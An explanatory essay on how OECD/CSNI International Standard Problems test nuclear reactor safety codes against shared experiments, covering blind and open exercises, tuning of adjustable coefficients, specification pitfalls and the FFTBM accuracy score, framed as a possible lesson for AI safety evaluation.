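# International standard problems: how nuclear safety codes are tested against shared experiments, and what this suggests for AI safety evaluation

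## What a standard problem is and why reactor safety needed one

An International Standard Problem (ISP) is an exercise in which institutions from several countries calculate the same reactor safety experiment with their own computer programs, then compare their results with each other and with the measurements. The Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), part of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, has run about fifty of them, the first in 1973. Some are blind, meaning that the organisers withhold the measurements until the calculations are submitted, while in open exercises the participants know the measurements beforehand. Government institutes that test AI models have begun to run similar joint tests, so the nuclear experience is of some use to them.

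### Why engineers calculate accidents

Engineers cannot test major accidents at full-size power plants, and experiments of the same size, pressure and power are impractical, as Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023) point out in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling*. So engineers run smaller experiments. To extend the results to a full-size plant, they use a safety analysis code, a computer program that calculates how a reactor, or part of one, behaves in an accident. The regulator sets limits for a few quantities, and the safety margin is the gap between each limit and the value the code predicts.

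The running example is the large-break loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at close to 300 °C. If one of the main pipes snaps, water escapes from both broken ends and the pressure collapses. Much of the water flashes into steam and leaves through the break. Engineers call this phase blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The metal tubes that hold the fuel, called cladding, are now surrounded mostly by steam, which cools them poorly. Emergency systems inject cold water, which refills the bottom of the vessel, then rises through the core and eventually wets the hot tubes again. The highest temperature the tubes reach during the accident is called the peak cladding temperature. It is a main safety criterion because cladding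 that gets too hot oxidises and turns brittle.

A code for this kind of accident has three parts: the balance equations for the fluid, the equations for heat conduction through solids, and the equations for the neutrons in the core (D'Auria, 2014, *Thermal Hydraulic Codes, their Potentialities and Uncertainties*). To use it, an analyst first divides the pipes, vessels and walls into cells, often several hundred, in a division called the nodalisation. The analyst writes the nodalisation into a file called the input deck, which also holds the dimensions and materials of the facility, the options chosen, and the initial and boundary conditions, meaning the state of the system at the start and whatever acts on it from outside during the test.

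For each cell, the code then keeps accounts. In the simplest form the mass account is

$$V\,\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\sum_{\text{in}}W-\sum_{\text{out}}W$$

where $V$ is the volume of the cell, $\rho$ the density of the fluid in it and $W$ the mass flow through each opening. The energy account has the same build, with one more term for the heat that comes off the wall:

$$V\,\frac{d(\rho u)}{dt}=\sum_{\text{in}}W h-\sum_{\text{out}}W h+H A\,(T_{\text{wall}}-T_{\text{fluid}})$$

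Here $u$ and $h$ are the internal energy and enthalpy per kilogram of fluid, $A$ is the wall area, and $H$ is the heat transfer coefficient. A third balance, for momentum, gives the flow between neighbouring cells from the pressure difference, gravity and friction. The code advances all three balances through the accident in small time steps.

Conservation of mass, momentum and energy is not in doubt, but the balances need quantities like $H$ that they do not supply. Heat passes far more easily into boiling water that touches the wall than into steam, and no conservation law gives the figure for either. Nor do these laws give the friction between steam and water, or the rate at which a boiling mixture can escape through a break. Engineers measure such quantities in the laboratory and fit a formula, called an empirical correlation, to the results. The code then uses these formulas to supply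 what the balances lack. In its report on scaling, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2016) warns that the constants in these formulas sometimes come from curve fitting and may depend strongly on the shape and size of the apparatus and on the state of the fluid. In ISP-7, an early example, formulas that developers had fitted to bundles of heated rods did not carry over to a single tube with water flowing inside it.

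How much a code relies on such formulas depends on its design. According to Petruzzi and D'Auria (2008), *Thermal-Hydraulic System Codes in Nuclear Reactor Safety and Qualification Procedures*, the first system codes, from the early 1970s, treated steam and water as a single well-stirred mixture with three balance equations. Later codes use separate balance equations for steam and water, which is more realistic but requires more correlations, because the code must also specify how the two exchange heat and momentum. Petruzzi and D'Auria name four reasons why a calculation departs from reality: deficient models, approximations in the numerical solution, the effects of nodalisation, and imperfect knowledge of the initial and boundary conditions. Only some of these are properties of the code, since the analyst creates the nodalisation.

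### Small experiments and the step up to the plant

There are two kinds of experiments behind the codes. A separate effects test isolates one process, such as the emptying of a pipe or the rewetting of a hot tube. An integral test uses a scaled model of a whole system, with pumps, steam generators and emergency injection, to see how the processes interact.

Integral facilities are much smaller than the reactors they represent. Semiscale, an American facility with electrically heated rods in place of fuel, had 1/2000 of the volume and power of a commercial plant. The German PKL facility had 1/134, though its rods were as long as real ones. LOFT, also American, had 1/50 of the volume and, in its later tests, a working nuclear core of 1,300 fuel rods, each about half the commercial length.

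Shrinking a plant changes its physics, and no design can keep every process in proportion at once. For example, a German model containment used in several exercises had about 1/100 of the volume of a commercial containment building, but its ratio of inner surface to volume was about 2.4, compared with 0.9 in the commercial building. Each unit of steam in the model therefore met far more cold wall than it would in a plant. Designers can calculate that distortion, but others are harder to foresee. Mascari and colleagues discuss small-scale tests of emergency cooling water that bypasses the core and escapes. They conclude that the flow pattern can change at larger sizes in ways that no extrapolation from the small tests predicts.

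Analysts cannot simply scale the result of a small test up to the size of a plant, so they have to run the code at full size, and their confidence in the answer rests on how well the code did on the small tests. A developer can check a code against a test whose result is already known, but this is a weak check because many codes have adjustable coefficients, and a user who knows the result can tell which way to adjust them. Even in ISP-50, some participants adjusted the coefficient that governs flow through the break to bring their curves closer to the data. The check is stronger if somebody else chooses the experiment, gives everyone the same description and, if possible, withholds the result.

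### How the series began

Only American institutions took part in the first two exercises. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000), a catalogue compiled by the engineer Helmut Karwat, the Aerojet Nuclear Company in Idaho ran ISP-1 between January and October 1973 with six institutions. The experiment used Edwards' pipe, a straight pipe about four metres long and seven centimetres across. The experimenters filled it with water at 240 °C and about seventy times atmospheric pressure, broke a glass disc, and recorded pressure, temperature and density as the water flashed to steam and rushed out. This isolated one process of a LOCA. The exercise revealed a weakness in codes that assume steam and water always share one temperature, because their temperatures differ when the pressure drops fast enough. ISP-2 used an integral test at Semiscale,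 with five institutions.

CSNI dates from 1973. Its members are senior scientists and engineers, along with representatives of the regulatory authorities, and it coordinates the agency's technical work on the safety of nuclear installations. ISP-3, which Canada hosted in 1975 and 1976, drew 14 institutions from 14 countries, and the exercises were international in practice from then on. They had American origins, and ISP-4 and ISP-5 were still also problems in the United States' own national series.

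One practical reason to run standard problems internationally was that countries do not all use the same codes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Standard Problem No. 50* (2012) lists the American codes RELAP, TRAC and TRACE, the French CATHARE, the German ATHLET, the Canadian CATHENA and the Korean MARS. Two regulators might therefore judge similar reactors with different codes, and neither could easily tell whether a disagreement came from the reactors or the codes. Experiments are also expensive, and analysts in other countries can use the results of a test that one country has paid for.

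CSNI published rules for the exercises in 1977 and has revised them several times since. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problem Procedures* (2004) lists seven objectives. The central one is to compare how well best-estimate codes, which are meant to give the most realistic answer rather than a deliberately pessimistic one, predict controlled experiments and real plant events. The rules give preference to these codes but also allow the tools that institutions use in actual safety studies. Other objectives are to expose deficiencies in the codes, supply information for quantifying their uncertainty, suggest further experiments, and help users see the limits of their own simulations and improve their ability. Karwat's foreword to the catalogue also lists "to demonstrate the competence of involved institutions" among the primary goals of CSNI's comparative studies.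 An ISP therefore always tests a code together with the people who ran it, and comparing their results with the measurement does not by itself separate the effects of the two.

### What the exercises covered

The early exercises mostly dealt with the LOCA, but the series later covered many other subjects. Of the exercises in the catalogue, 18 used an integral test of the reactor's cooling system and 16 used a separate effects test. Ten dealt with the containment, the building meant to hold in whatever the reactor releases. One covered the cooling system and containment together, and one was a seismic test of a concrete wall. Several of the separate effects tests examined damage to overheated fuel, molten core material eating into concrete, and the transport of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. Two of the containment exercises examined how hydrogen, which forms when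 hot cladding reacts with steam, spreads through a building where it might later burn. The later exercises listed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's index of CSNI reports continue in this direction, with ISP-46 on a severe accident experiment, ISP-48 on the strength of a quarter-scale concrete containment and ISP-49 on hydrogen combustion.

Only one exercise used a real accident at a commercial plant, the rupture of a steam generator tube at Doel 2 in Belgium, which became ISP-20. It had the advantage of involving no scaling, but the conference paper *A Few Examples of ISPs Addressing Specific Reactor Safety Problems* (2008) reports that participants had limited access to precise plant data and that nobody knew in enough detail how the plant's sensors behaved. Power stations also carry far fewer instruments than experimental rigs do.

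Published totals for the series differ, mostly for clerical reasons, but "about fifty" is accurate enough. The catalogue runs from ISP-1 to ISP-43. CSNI cancelled ISP-32, which leaves 42, and three containment problems (CASP 1 to 3) and the seismic problem, all numbered separately, bring the total to 46. The catalogue's table of contributing countries also adds up to 46, but its foreword gives the total as 47. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's report on ISP-50 lists the number of earlier exercises as 49, apparently because that was the previous number in the series. The total through ISP-50 would be 53 by the catalogue's method of counting.

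### Standard problems, benchmarks and round robins

CSNI has sponsored three kinds of comparative study, and Karwat's foreword separates them by what serves as the yardstick.

In a standard problem, participants calculate a physical event that took place, and their results are judged against instrument measurements of that event.

In a computational benchmark, participants receive the same equations and compare their numerical methods for solving them. The results are judged against the exact solution, if it is known. Usually it isn't, and participants then face what the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency catalogue calls an "often insurmountable difficulty" in deciding which submission is closest to reality.

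In a round robin test, laboratories examine the same pieces of material with non-destructive techniques and report what they find, without predicting anything. The pieces are then cut open to check the reports. In the PISC trials of steel components, the organisers deliberately put flaws in the pieces, and the destructive inspection showed which laboratories had found them.

The difference between the first two kinds is easy to underrate because both produce a graph with a dozen curves on it. In a standard problem, one more curve comes from the experiment. Without it, the calculations can only be compared with each other, and they can agree closely without being right. Most of the participants in ISP-3 used versions of a single code, RELAP-4, so if their curves had coincided, the shared code would have been part of the reason. Codes with different names can also share a correlation, and if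 that correlation is wrong, their results will all be wrong together.

The ISP-3 calculations diverged widely, and there were so many possible causes that the participants could not agree on any conclusions. One recommendation was to repeat the exercise with the empirical formulas fixed in advance and compare the results with an agreed "benchmark solution". That is a sensible way to find out how much of the divergence comes from the numerical methods, but it would not have shown whether the formulas were any good. Testing the formulas requires comparing them with the measurements from the heated tube.

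Measurements can also be wrong. In ISP-5, the instruments at LOFT recorded an outflow through the break of about 1.39 times all the water the system had held at the start, and the flow measurements needed a correction factor of 0.72. Tallying the water revealed the error without relying on any of the calculations under test. A benchmark without a known solution offers no comparable check.

A study's name does not reliably show which kind it is. Karwat noted that people outside CSNI sometimes used "benchmark" for exercises of the ISP type, and the usage has since spread to CSNI itself. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency index, which runs to early 2026, lists no standard problem with a number above 50, but it does list a 2025 report on a "benchmark activity" built around an experiment at PKL, the same facility that supplied ISP-10. What such a study can establish depends on what the organisers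 compared the answers with.

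## Choosing the experiment, writing the specification and withholding the result

CSNI's rules govern how an experiment becomes a standard problem and how much participants learn about it before they calculate. The current version, and the latest in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's index of CSNI reports, is revision 4 of CSNI Report No. 17. The agency issued it in March 2004 after surveying its members on how to improve the exercises. CSNI's operating plan for 2017 to 2022 (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021) also sets out general rules for starting any new activity.

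### From proposal to approval

A member country proposes an experiment and names a host organisation, which will specify the problem, collect the calculations and write the comparison report. The proposal goes to the CSNI working group for the subject at least 30 days before its next meeting. It states the purpose of the exercise and the main physical phenomena, and describes the facility, the test conditions, and the number, type and expected accuracy of the instruments. For a blind exercise, the country also states how long it will withhold the data. Other members can then judge whether their codes can handle the problem and what they would gain from taking part.

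The working group chooses among the proposals by their relevance to its priorities and to the seven objectives. These objectives include improving understanding of real and postulated accidents and finding out how efficient and practicable the codes are, which is why participants report how long they took to prepare the input deck and how much computer time they used. A Programme Review Group then advises CSNI, which endorses the proposal, asks for changes or turns it down.

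The operating plan also sets general criteria, such as that new work should suit international cooperation and be likely to produce conclusive results in a reasonable time. Companies may take part, but the Nuclear Energy Agency reserves the lead for governmental, research or independent technical support organisations, to keep the results free of commercial interests.

### Which kind of experiment to choose

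CSNI accepts separate effects tests, integral tests and real plant events. Faults are easiest to trace in a separate effects test. In ISP-7, the single-tube test, the experimenters held the pressure, flow and power constant, so a wrong wall temperature pointed to how the code handled rewetting. But the organisers concluded that the results did not show how well the codes could predict a plant's behaviour.

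An integral test resembles a plant more closely than a separate effects test does, but an error in one process spreads to the others. ISP-26 used a Japanese facility to simulate a small-break LOCA. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency catalogue, the participants reproduced the important phenomena but got the amounts wrong. Their codes put the remaining water in the wrong parts of the circuit, which led to errors in the core water level and the heater rod temperatures. The main difficulty was predicting the flow through the break. The organisers recommended giving participants the measured break flow in similar future exercises and putting more emphasis on separate effects tests. Supplying the break flow makes the remaining errors easier to see, but the exercise no longer tests whether the code can predict that flow, as it must in a plant calculation.

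Records of a real plant event can be very poor. At Doel 2, the recorded times were uncertain by two minutes, and some records were a further 20 minutes out of step with others. The ruptured tube initially leaked about 15 kg of water per second, or roughly 1.8 tonnes in two minutes. The organisers drew only qualitative conclusions about whether the models work at full size.

Choosing an experiment involves compromises. ISP-17 used the containment of Marviken, a decommissioned Swedish nuclear plant, where engineers could run a planned experiment in a full-size building. But the containment's layout did not resemble that of typical containments of its type. The 2004 rules also encourage a follow-up calculation for a full-size reactor, although without a measurement this is only a benchmark.

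### What the specification contains

The host has four to six months after CSNI's endorsement to send out the specification. It includes engineering drawings with all dimensions and materials, and the host should make "no assumptions on what is important", because a detail one analyst can ignore may matter in another's nodalisation. In ISP-22, on a complete loss of feedwater in the Italian SPES facility, participants had trouble modelling some compact metal parts that stored a disproportionate amount of heat. They also had trouble modelling the facility's heat losses, which the organisers had not adequately specified before the task began.

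The specification also gives the exact positions of the instruments and their expected error bands, and lists the quantities and times for which participants must submit results. Positions matter because a code calculates one average temperature for a whole cell, while a sensor may measure the temperature at a point. Participants should use the code's default values and user guidelines where these exist, or explain why they don't. At least one of their calculations, even if only a sensitivity study, should use the same kind of method as their reactor calculations. Otherwise an institution could do well with a specially refined model that it never uses for a plant.

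For a blind exercise, the host first gives the planned initial and boundary conditions. The experiment rarely matches these exactly, so the host should send the measured values later. Analysts can build and check their input decks with the planned values, then substitute the measured ones with little extra work. If they kept the planned values, part of the disagreement with the experiment would come from starting in a different state.

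The host must also decide how much of the physics to supply as input. ISP-19 was about fuel rods whose cladding swells and bursts as it heats up, and the organisers offered several options. Participants could start from the power and the coolant entering the bundle and calculate everything else. Or they could use the measured cladding temperatures, plus either the heat transfer coefficients or the gas pressure inside the rods, and calculate only how the rods responded. The organisers later advised against supplying cladding temperatures together with heat transfer coefficients.

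When some plant data are commercial secrets, the specification contains only the minimum that the exercise needs, and the host supplies the sensitive data in a ready-made input deck. For Doel 2, participants received a deck for the code RELAP5. The organisers considered this acceptable as long as someone had validated the data, for example against the plant's commissioning tests. But a ready-made deck already contains another analyst's nodalisation and other choices. Participants who keep it share any mistakes in it, and the exercise reveals less about their own skill. The calculated steam generator values for Doel 2 still scattered widely because users had modified the deck.

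The host then explains the specification and answers questions at a workshop of up to two days. CSNI strongly recommends inviting the developers of widely used codes, and suggests inviting the organisers of earlier exercises on the same subject. During the exercise, the host answers all questions in writing and copies the answers to everyone, so that all participants have the same information.

### How ISP-3 went wrong

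Without a clear specification, the participants in ISP-3 could not agree on any conclusions. The experiment looked simple. It used a vertical tube four metres long and 21 millimetres wide, with almost ten metres of unheated pipe above it and about as much below. The tube held water at nearly a hundred times atmospheric pressure, and the experimenters let the water escape while they heated the tube with a constant 109 kW. Participants had to calculate the pressures, the temperatures of the water and the heater surface, and the mass of water left in the system.

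The participants were confused about the correct initial conditions, and they also used different discharge models and nodalisations. Suppose $y$ is a calculated temperature, $x$ an initial condition and $m$ a coefficient in the discharge model. For small differences, two analysts' answers differ by about

$$y_1-y_2\approx\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}(x_1-x_2)+\frac{\partial y}{\partial m}(m_1-m_2)$$

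If both analysts start from the same condition, the first term is zero and the difference between their results shows the effect of the models. Nobody could assume that the term was zero in ISP-3. Good measurements might still have shown which calculations were closer to reality, but the actual initial conditions were uncertain and the instruments were not adequate for this.

This was a separate effects test, the kind of experiment that should be easiest to interpret. The 2004 rules require a proposal to describe the instruments before CSNI selects the experiment. They also require participants to check the specification for gaps, and each participant to report the specified initial conditions next to the ones actually used. Reporting both sets of conditions would have exposed much of the confusion in ISP-3.

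### From submission to the final report

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends the following timetable.

| Step | Responsible | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and first workshop | Host organisation | Within 6 months of CSNI's approval |
| Calculations | Participants | Within 6 months of the first workshop |
| Preliminary comparison report | Host organisation | Within 6 months of submission |
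| Second workshop | Host organisation and participants | 2 months after the comparison report |
| Peer review and report to CSNI | Working group | 2 years after the original approval |
| Final document | Host organisation | Within 2 months of CSNI's approval of the report |

The schedule is tight. The steps up to the second workshop take 20 months, which leaves four months to revise the report and have outsiders review it. Among the earlier exercises, the second containment problem took about two years, and ISP-22, which had blind and open phases, ran from November 1987 to July 1991.

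Participants submit their results and report which version of the code they used, any changes they made to it, the nodalisation, the time steps and the options they chose. The host plots the calculations against the measurements, with error bands, and circulates a preliminary report. At the second workshop, the participants discuss what the differences mean. CSNI encourages the developers of each widely used code to meet its users beforehand and report their conclusions.

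Once participants have submitted their calculations, they can also begin what the rules call post-ISP analysis. They vary the nodalisation, the time step or a code option to see how much the results change, concentrating on large deviations from the data. They may present this work at the second workshop and add it to the final report as an appendix. If there is enough of it, they can ask for another workshop.

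The host proposes peer reviewers who, as far as possible, did not take part in the exercise, and the secretary of the working group selects from them. Four people sign the final draft: someone from the host organisation as author, the review coordinator for the science, a quality assurance reviewer, and the chair of the working group. The draft then goes to the Programme Review Group and to CSNI for approval.

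### Why CSNI prefers blind exercises

CSNI recommends blind exercises "where possible". A calculation can be blind even if the experiment has already been run. In ISP-24, on molten core material eroding concrete, participants calculated a completed test without seeing the results, which the organisers withheld.

The main reason for blinding is to prevent tuning, the adjustment of a calculation to fit a known answer. For the flow through a break, many analysts multiply the flow that their code calculates by an adjustable factor:

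$$W_{\text{break}}=C\,W_{\text{model}}$$

An analyst who has seen how fast the pressure fell can choose $C$ to reproduce the curve. A close match is then little evidence about the quality of the model behind $W_{\text{model}}$. In ISP-11, an open exercise on a small-break test at LOFT, most participants calculated the fall in pressure accurately, but with a variety of such multipliers. For an accident at a full-size plant, the analyst has to choose $C$ without a measured curve, and a blind exercise tests participants under the same condition.

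Tuning can be unintentional. An analyst whose curve misses the data will look for mistakes, and is likely to stop looking once the curve fits. Mistakes that happen to improve the fit are then less likely to be found.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency catalogue labels two exercises, ISP-15 and ISP-33, "double-blind" without defining the term. It probably means that the participants lacked the results and also did not know exactly how the test had run. According to the entry for ISP-33, a Finnish test of natural circulation, a safety valve leaked during the test, and the participants did not know this when they made their predictions. The term could also mean that they had no earlier data from the same facility. In either case, they knew less than participants in an ordinary blind exercise with measured initial conditions. This makes their errors harder to interpret, because a calculation can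 be wrong even if the code is good when it leaves out something the participants did not know about, such as the leak.

Blinding is sometimes impractical. The country that owns the data decides whether it can withhold them, and years may pass before anyone proposes an exercise on an accident like the one at Doel 2. The organisers of ISP-37, on airborne particles in a containment with several compartments, chose an open exercise because the experiment and the facility were so complex. ISP-38 was open because it tested whether the codes were applicable at all at very low pressures, for which they had not been developed.

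An exercise can also be partly blind. In ISP-28, on the destruction of a fuel bundle, participants received the thermal conditions around the bundle and predicted the damage blind. Several exercises, including ISP-50, had a blind phase followed by an open one. Comparing the two phases shows how much the calculations improve once participants know the result, but not why. After ISP-15, participants submitted new calculations in which they had corrected input errors, changed the break flow multiplier or altered the nodalisation. Changing the multiplier may be tuning, but it brings the curve closer to the data just as correcting a real error does. In ISP-33, some of the improvement came from learning about the leaking valve.

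### The containment problems and the limits of blinding

The first two containment problems, CASP 1 and CASP 2, do not fit the pattern expected if tuning were easy and common, which is that calculations lie closer together in open exercises than in blind ones. Both used the small German model containment. In CASP 1, steam from a broken pipe entered a chain of six compartments. In CASP 2, hot pressurised water burst into the smallest of six compartments and spread along two branches. German organisers had already run a blind national exercise on the CASP 2 experiment.

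Nguyen and Winkler (1982), in *Comparison Report on OECD-CSNI Containment Standard Problem No.2*, report that in both problems the open results were on average spread as widely as the blind ones. The participants in CASP 2 had plenty of time to tune, since they received the experimental results in mid-April 1980 and most submitted their calculations between the end of October and mid-November.

The results did not converge, possibly for several reasons. The spread was already about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so many participants may have seen little to gain from further adjustment. Tuning would also have been difficult. Participants had to match seven pressure differences and 14 local temperatures in the first 2.5 seconds alone, and Nguyen and Winkler found it hard to link the choice of input values to the quality of the results because the effects partly cancelled out. A few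 systematic deviations from the data remained, which suggests that nobody tuned very hard.

The comparison was also not controlled. Six international organisations took part in the blind exercise as well, and some calculations in the "open" set were blind, including the French ones for the two longer time intervals. Finally, the width of the band measures how far the calculations differ from one another, so the whole band could have moved towards the measurements without narrowing.

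So the containment problems are weak evidence that blinding is unnecessary, and the workshop that discussed CASP 2 recommended another blind problem, preferably in a larger facility. The containment problems do show that participants can know the measured result and still fail to reproduce it, and later exercises support this. In ISP-13, a large-break test at LOFT, the late entries from participants who could have known the result had much the same faults as the blind ones. In ISP-37, an open exercise, the calculated concentrations of airborne particles differed by up to a factor of a hundred. A bad result in an open exercise is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a good one may be due to tuning.

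A good result in a blind exercise is stronger evidence that a code is sound, but errors can cancel even without tuning. In ISP-9, a blind exercise on another small break at LOFT, the predicted pressures agreed reasonably well with the data even though the predicted break flows differed significantly. Participants may also have adjusted their codes to earlier tests in the same facility. The rules require the host country to state how long the data will be withheld, but they do not specify who may see them in the meantime. The German institute GRS led CASP 2 and also submitted calculations. This gave it no special advantage in an open exercise, but in a blind one its analysts would have to work without access to the data.

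Blinding can make a faulty specification more damaging, because participants cannot use the results to spot the error. In ISP-40, which studied particles settling inside a pipe, the organisers gave participants the wrong steam flow rate for the blind calculation of the deposits and discovered the mistake only before the second phase.

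## Comparing the calculations with the measurement

After the deadline, the host organisation has too many curves to compare easily by eye. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency catalogue, ISP-5, a large-break test at LOFT, had 43 measured quantities for comparison. Eight institutions took part, so if each had calculated every quantity, the host would have had 344 curves. Hosts therefore use graphs, tables of event times, a check on whether each physical phenomenon occurs in the calculation at all, and sometimes a numerical score.

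### Graphs and event times

The basic tool is the overlay plot, in which the host draws all the calculated curves for a quantity on the same axes as the measured one, with an error band around the measurement. Calculations that fall inside the band agree with the experiment to within measurement error, so it makes little sense to rank them. If a calculation falls outside the band, either it is wrong or the band is too narrow. If the host groups the curves by code, the plot also shows user effects, which are differences between calculations that use the same code version and the same specifications.

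CSNI later returned to LOFT test L2-5, the large-break LOCA behind ISP-13, in a programme called BEMUSE (Best-Estimate Methods Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation). Thirteen organisations, this time knowing the results, submitted 14 new calculations using six codes. Prošek and Mavko (2009) analysed all 14 in *Quantitative Code Assessment with Fast Fourier Transform Based Method*. The measured sequence was as follows.

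| Event | Time after the break opened |
|---|---|
| Reactor shuts down | 0.24 ± 0.01 s |
| Accumulators begin to inject water | 16.8 ± 0.1 s |
| High-pressure pumps begin to inject water | 23.90 ± 0.02 s |
| Cladding reaches its peak of 1,078 ± 13 K | 28.47 ± 0.02 s |
| Low-pressure pumps begin to inject water | 37.32 ± 0.02 s |
| Water has rewetted the cladding | 65 ± 2 s |

A table like this helps to separate causes from consequences. The accumulators are tanks of pressurised water that empty by themselves once the pressure in the reactor circuit falls low enough, which in this test meant below about 42 atmospheres. In at least four of the calculations, the pressure after 15 to 20 seconds was 10 to 20 atmospheres too low, so the accumulators started too early. The table would show an error in the injection time, but the fault to look for is whatever made the calculated pressure fall too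 fast.

### Whether the right things happen

Before calculating any score, analysts check whether the code reproduces the physics of the test. They divide the test into phases and list what should happen in each, such as the vessel emptying or the rods drying out and rewetting. In BEMUSE, they then graded each calculated curve as excellent, reasonable, minimal or unqualified. Prošek and Mavko consider a score meaningless if the calculation misses any listed phenomenon.

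Two curves in BEMUSE received the lowest grade. In the calculation by the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the water entering the core dropped to about 320 K after 20 seconds, roughly the temperature of the cold emergency water. In the one by the Russian design office Gidropress, the steam generator pressure oscillated unphysically. Under a strict reading of the rules, neither calculation should have been scored. Prošek and Mavko scored them anyway, and both curves did very badly. Visual review can also miss errors. None of the 14 calculations reproduced the fluid temperature at the top of the reactor vessel, and the BEMUSE review did not mention this.

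The check on the course of events matters because a code can get a single number right through errors that cancel. Peak cladding temperature is the highest point on a curve that rises while the rods are dry and falls when water returns. If a code calculates too little cooling of the dry rods but too early a return of water, the first error raises the peak and the second lowers it. The calculated peak may then match the measured one even though the calculated accident differs from the real one.

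A calculation can also get the peak right and a later part of the curve wrong. GRS's calculation followed the measured temperature of the hottest rod well for 35 seconds, including the peak, and BEMUSE participants rated it a good reference for the maximum temperature. But it got the time of rewetting wrong, and its curve for that rod had the worst score of the 14 over the whole test. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) calculated a peak of 980 K, which was 98 K too low and far outside the error band, yet its curve had the best score. GRS's calculation is therefore better for checking a temperature limit, while KAERI's is better for estimating how long the cladding stays hot.

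### The Fourier method

The most widely used score is the Fast Fourier Transform Based Method (FFTBM). *Application of the FFT method to evaluate the accuracy of SBLOCA data* reports that the University of Pisa developed it and passed it on to institutions abroad. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency distributes software for it, and analysts have applied the method to several standard problems, including ISP-22, ISP-35 and ISP-50.

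A Fourier transform rewrites a curve as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry its general course and fast ones its sharp changes, and the amplitude of each wave gives its size. The analyst first interpolates the calculated and measured curves onto the same evenly spaced times, then subtracts one from the other to get the error:

$$\Delta F(t)=F_{\text{calc}}(t)-F_{\text{exp}}(t)$$

The analyst transforms both the error and the measured curve, adds up the amplitudes of each, and divides. The result is the average amplitude, AA:

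$$AA=\frac{\sum_n|\widetilde{\Delta F}(f_n)|}{\sum_n|\widetilde{F}_{\text{exp}}(f_n)|}$$

Here the tilde marks a transformed curve and $f_n$ is the frequency of the $n$th wave. If the error has amplitudes of 2, 1 and 1, and the measured curve has amplitudes of 10, 6 and 4, then AA is 4/20 = 0.2. *Use of Fast Fourier Transform for Sensitivity Analysis* (Prošek and Leskovar, 2015) describes AA as "a sort of average fractional difference". A perfect calculation scores 0, and one that returned zero throughout would score 1, because its error would be as large as the measurement.

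The method also yields a weighted frequency, which indicates whether the error is mostly slow or mostly fast:

$$WF=\frac{\sum_n|\widetilde{\Delta F}(f_n)|\,f_n}{\sum_n|\widetilde{\Delta F}(f_n)|}$$

If the three waves in the example have frequencies of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 cycles per second, WF is (0 + 0.1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.075 cycles per second. A low value indicates a steady offset or slow drift, and a high one indicates spikes or oscillations. Analysts have often calculated WF but, according to Prošek and Mavko, have not based any judgement on it.

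To score a whole calculation, the analyst usually selects 20 to 25 quantities and computes $AA_{\text{tot}}$, the weighted average of their AA values. Each weight is the product of three factors: how accurately the quantity can be measured, how much it matters for safety, and a correction that makes its typical AA comparable to that of the reactor pressure. The following example uses the method's standard factors with invented AA values.

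| Quantity | AA | Measurement × safety × correction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | 0.08 | 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Cladding temperature | 0.50 | 0.9 × 1.0 × 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Break flow | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.20 |

$$AA_{\text{tot}}=\frac{1.00\times0.08+1.08\times0.50+0.20\times0.90}{1.00+1.08+0.20}\approx0.35$$

A plain average would be 0.49. The difference matters because the method's users accept a calculation only if $AA_{\text{tot}}$ is below 0.4. They call a score up to 0.3 very good, up to 0.5 good, up to 0.7 poor, and anything higher very poor. The reactor pressure also has its own, stricter limit of 0.1. (A score of 0.45 is therefore "good" but not acceptable.)

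Thresholds had already been proposed when D'Auria (1992) set out to qualify the method further in *Qualification of the Fast Fourier Transform based methodology*. The acceptability limit came from experience with several hundred calculations, so it shows how a calculation compares with what codes usually achieve. That level of accuracy may differ from what a safety decision needs.

### What the scores showed for LOFT L2-5

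With the original method, the BEMUSE calculations scored between 0.197 (KAERI) and 0.437 (Gidropress), and 13 of the 14 were below 0.4. Prošek and Mavko found that most of the calculations were close together and that none was clearly superior in every respect.

The total score can hide serious problems. The calculation from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia scored 0.277, which counts as very good. But in its submitted data, the reactor circuit started with 5,290 kg of water, gained 2,168 kg of emergency water and lost 7,874 kg through the break. That would leave minus 416 kg, yet the submitted curve for the remaining water ended at 1,571 kg. About three quarters of the outflow also left through the wrong side of the break. The fault may lie in the submitted files rather than the calculation, as it did for GRS, whose separate break flows did not add up to its total break flow. Either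 way, adding up the water exposed the problem. The Fourier score for the flow on the wrong side of the break also stood out as bad, but flow rates have so little weight that it barely affected the total score.

KAERI's first place depended on which quantities the participants had chosen. Four of the 18 scored curves were cladding temperatures, which BEMUSE participants had included to represent different parts of the core. These four contributed 45% of the average total. KAERI did best on them, and without them three other calculations would have ranked ahead of it.

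### Objections to the score

In *Review of Application of FFTBM Method for Code Accuracy Quantification*, which surveys 30 years of the method's use, D'Auria (2022) acknowledges that the average amplitude (AA) depends on the time windows, weights and number of data points chosen.

The time window matters because an AA for the whole test combines periods of good and poor agreement, as it did for GRS's hottest rod. To address this, Prošek and Mavko recalculate AA every five seconds, each time over the whole interval since the start of the test, and plot it against time. The plot shows when an error begins and how much it adds to AA.

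Plotting AA this way exposed a defect in the original method. AA sometimes rose and then fell again while the error was still there. The Fourier transform treats a record as one cycle of an endlessly repeating signal. In a LOCA, the pressure ends far below where it started, so the repeated signal has to jump back up at the start of each cycle. This artificial jump adds to the amplitudes of the measured curve, which are in the denominator of AA, and so makes AA smaller. Prošek and Leskovar suspect that the original developers were not sufficiently aware of this.

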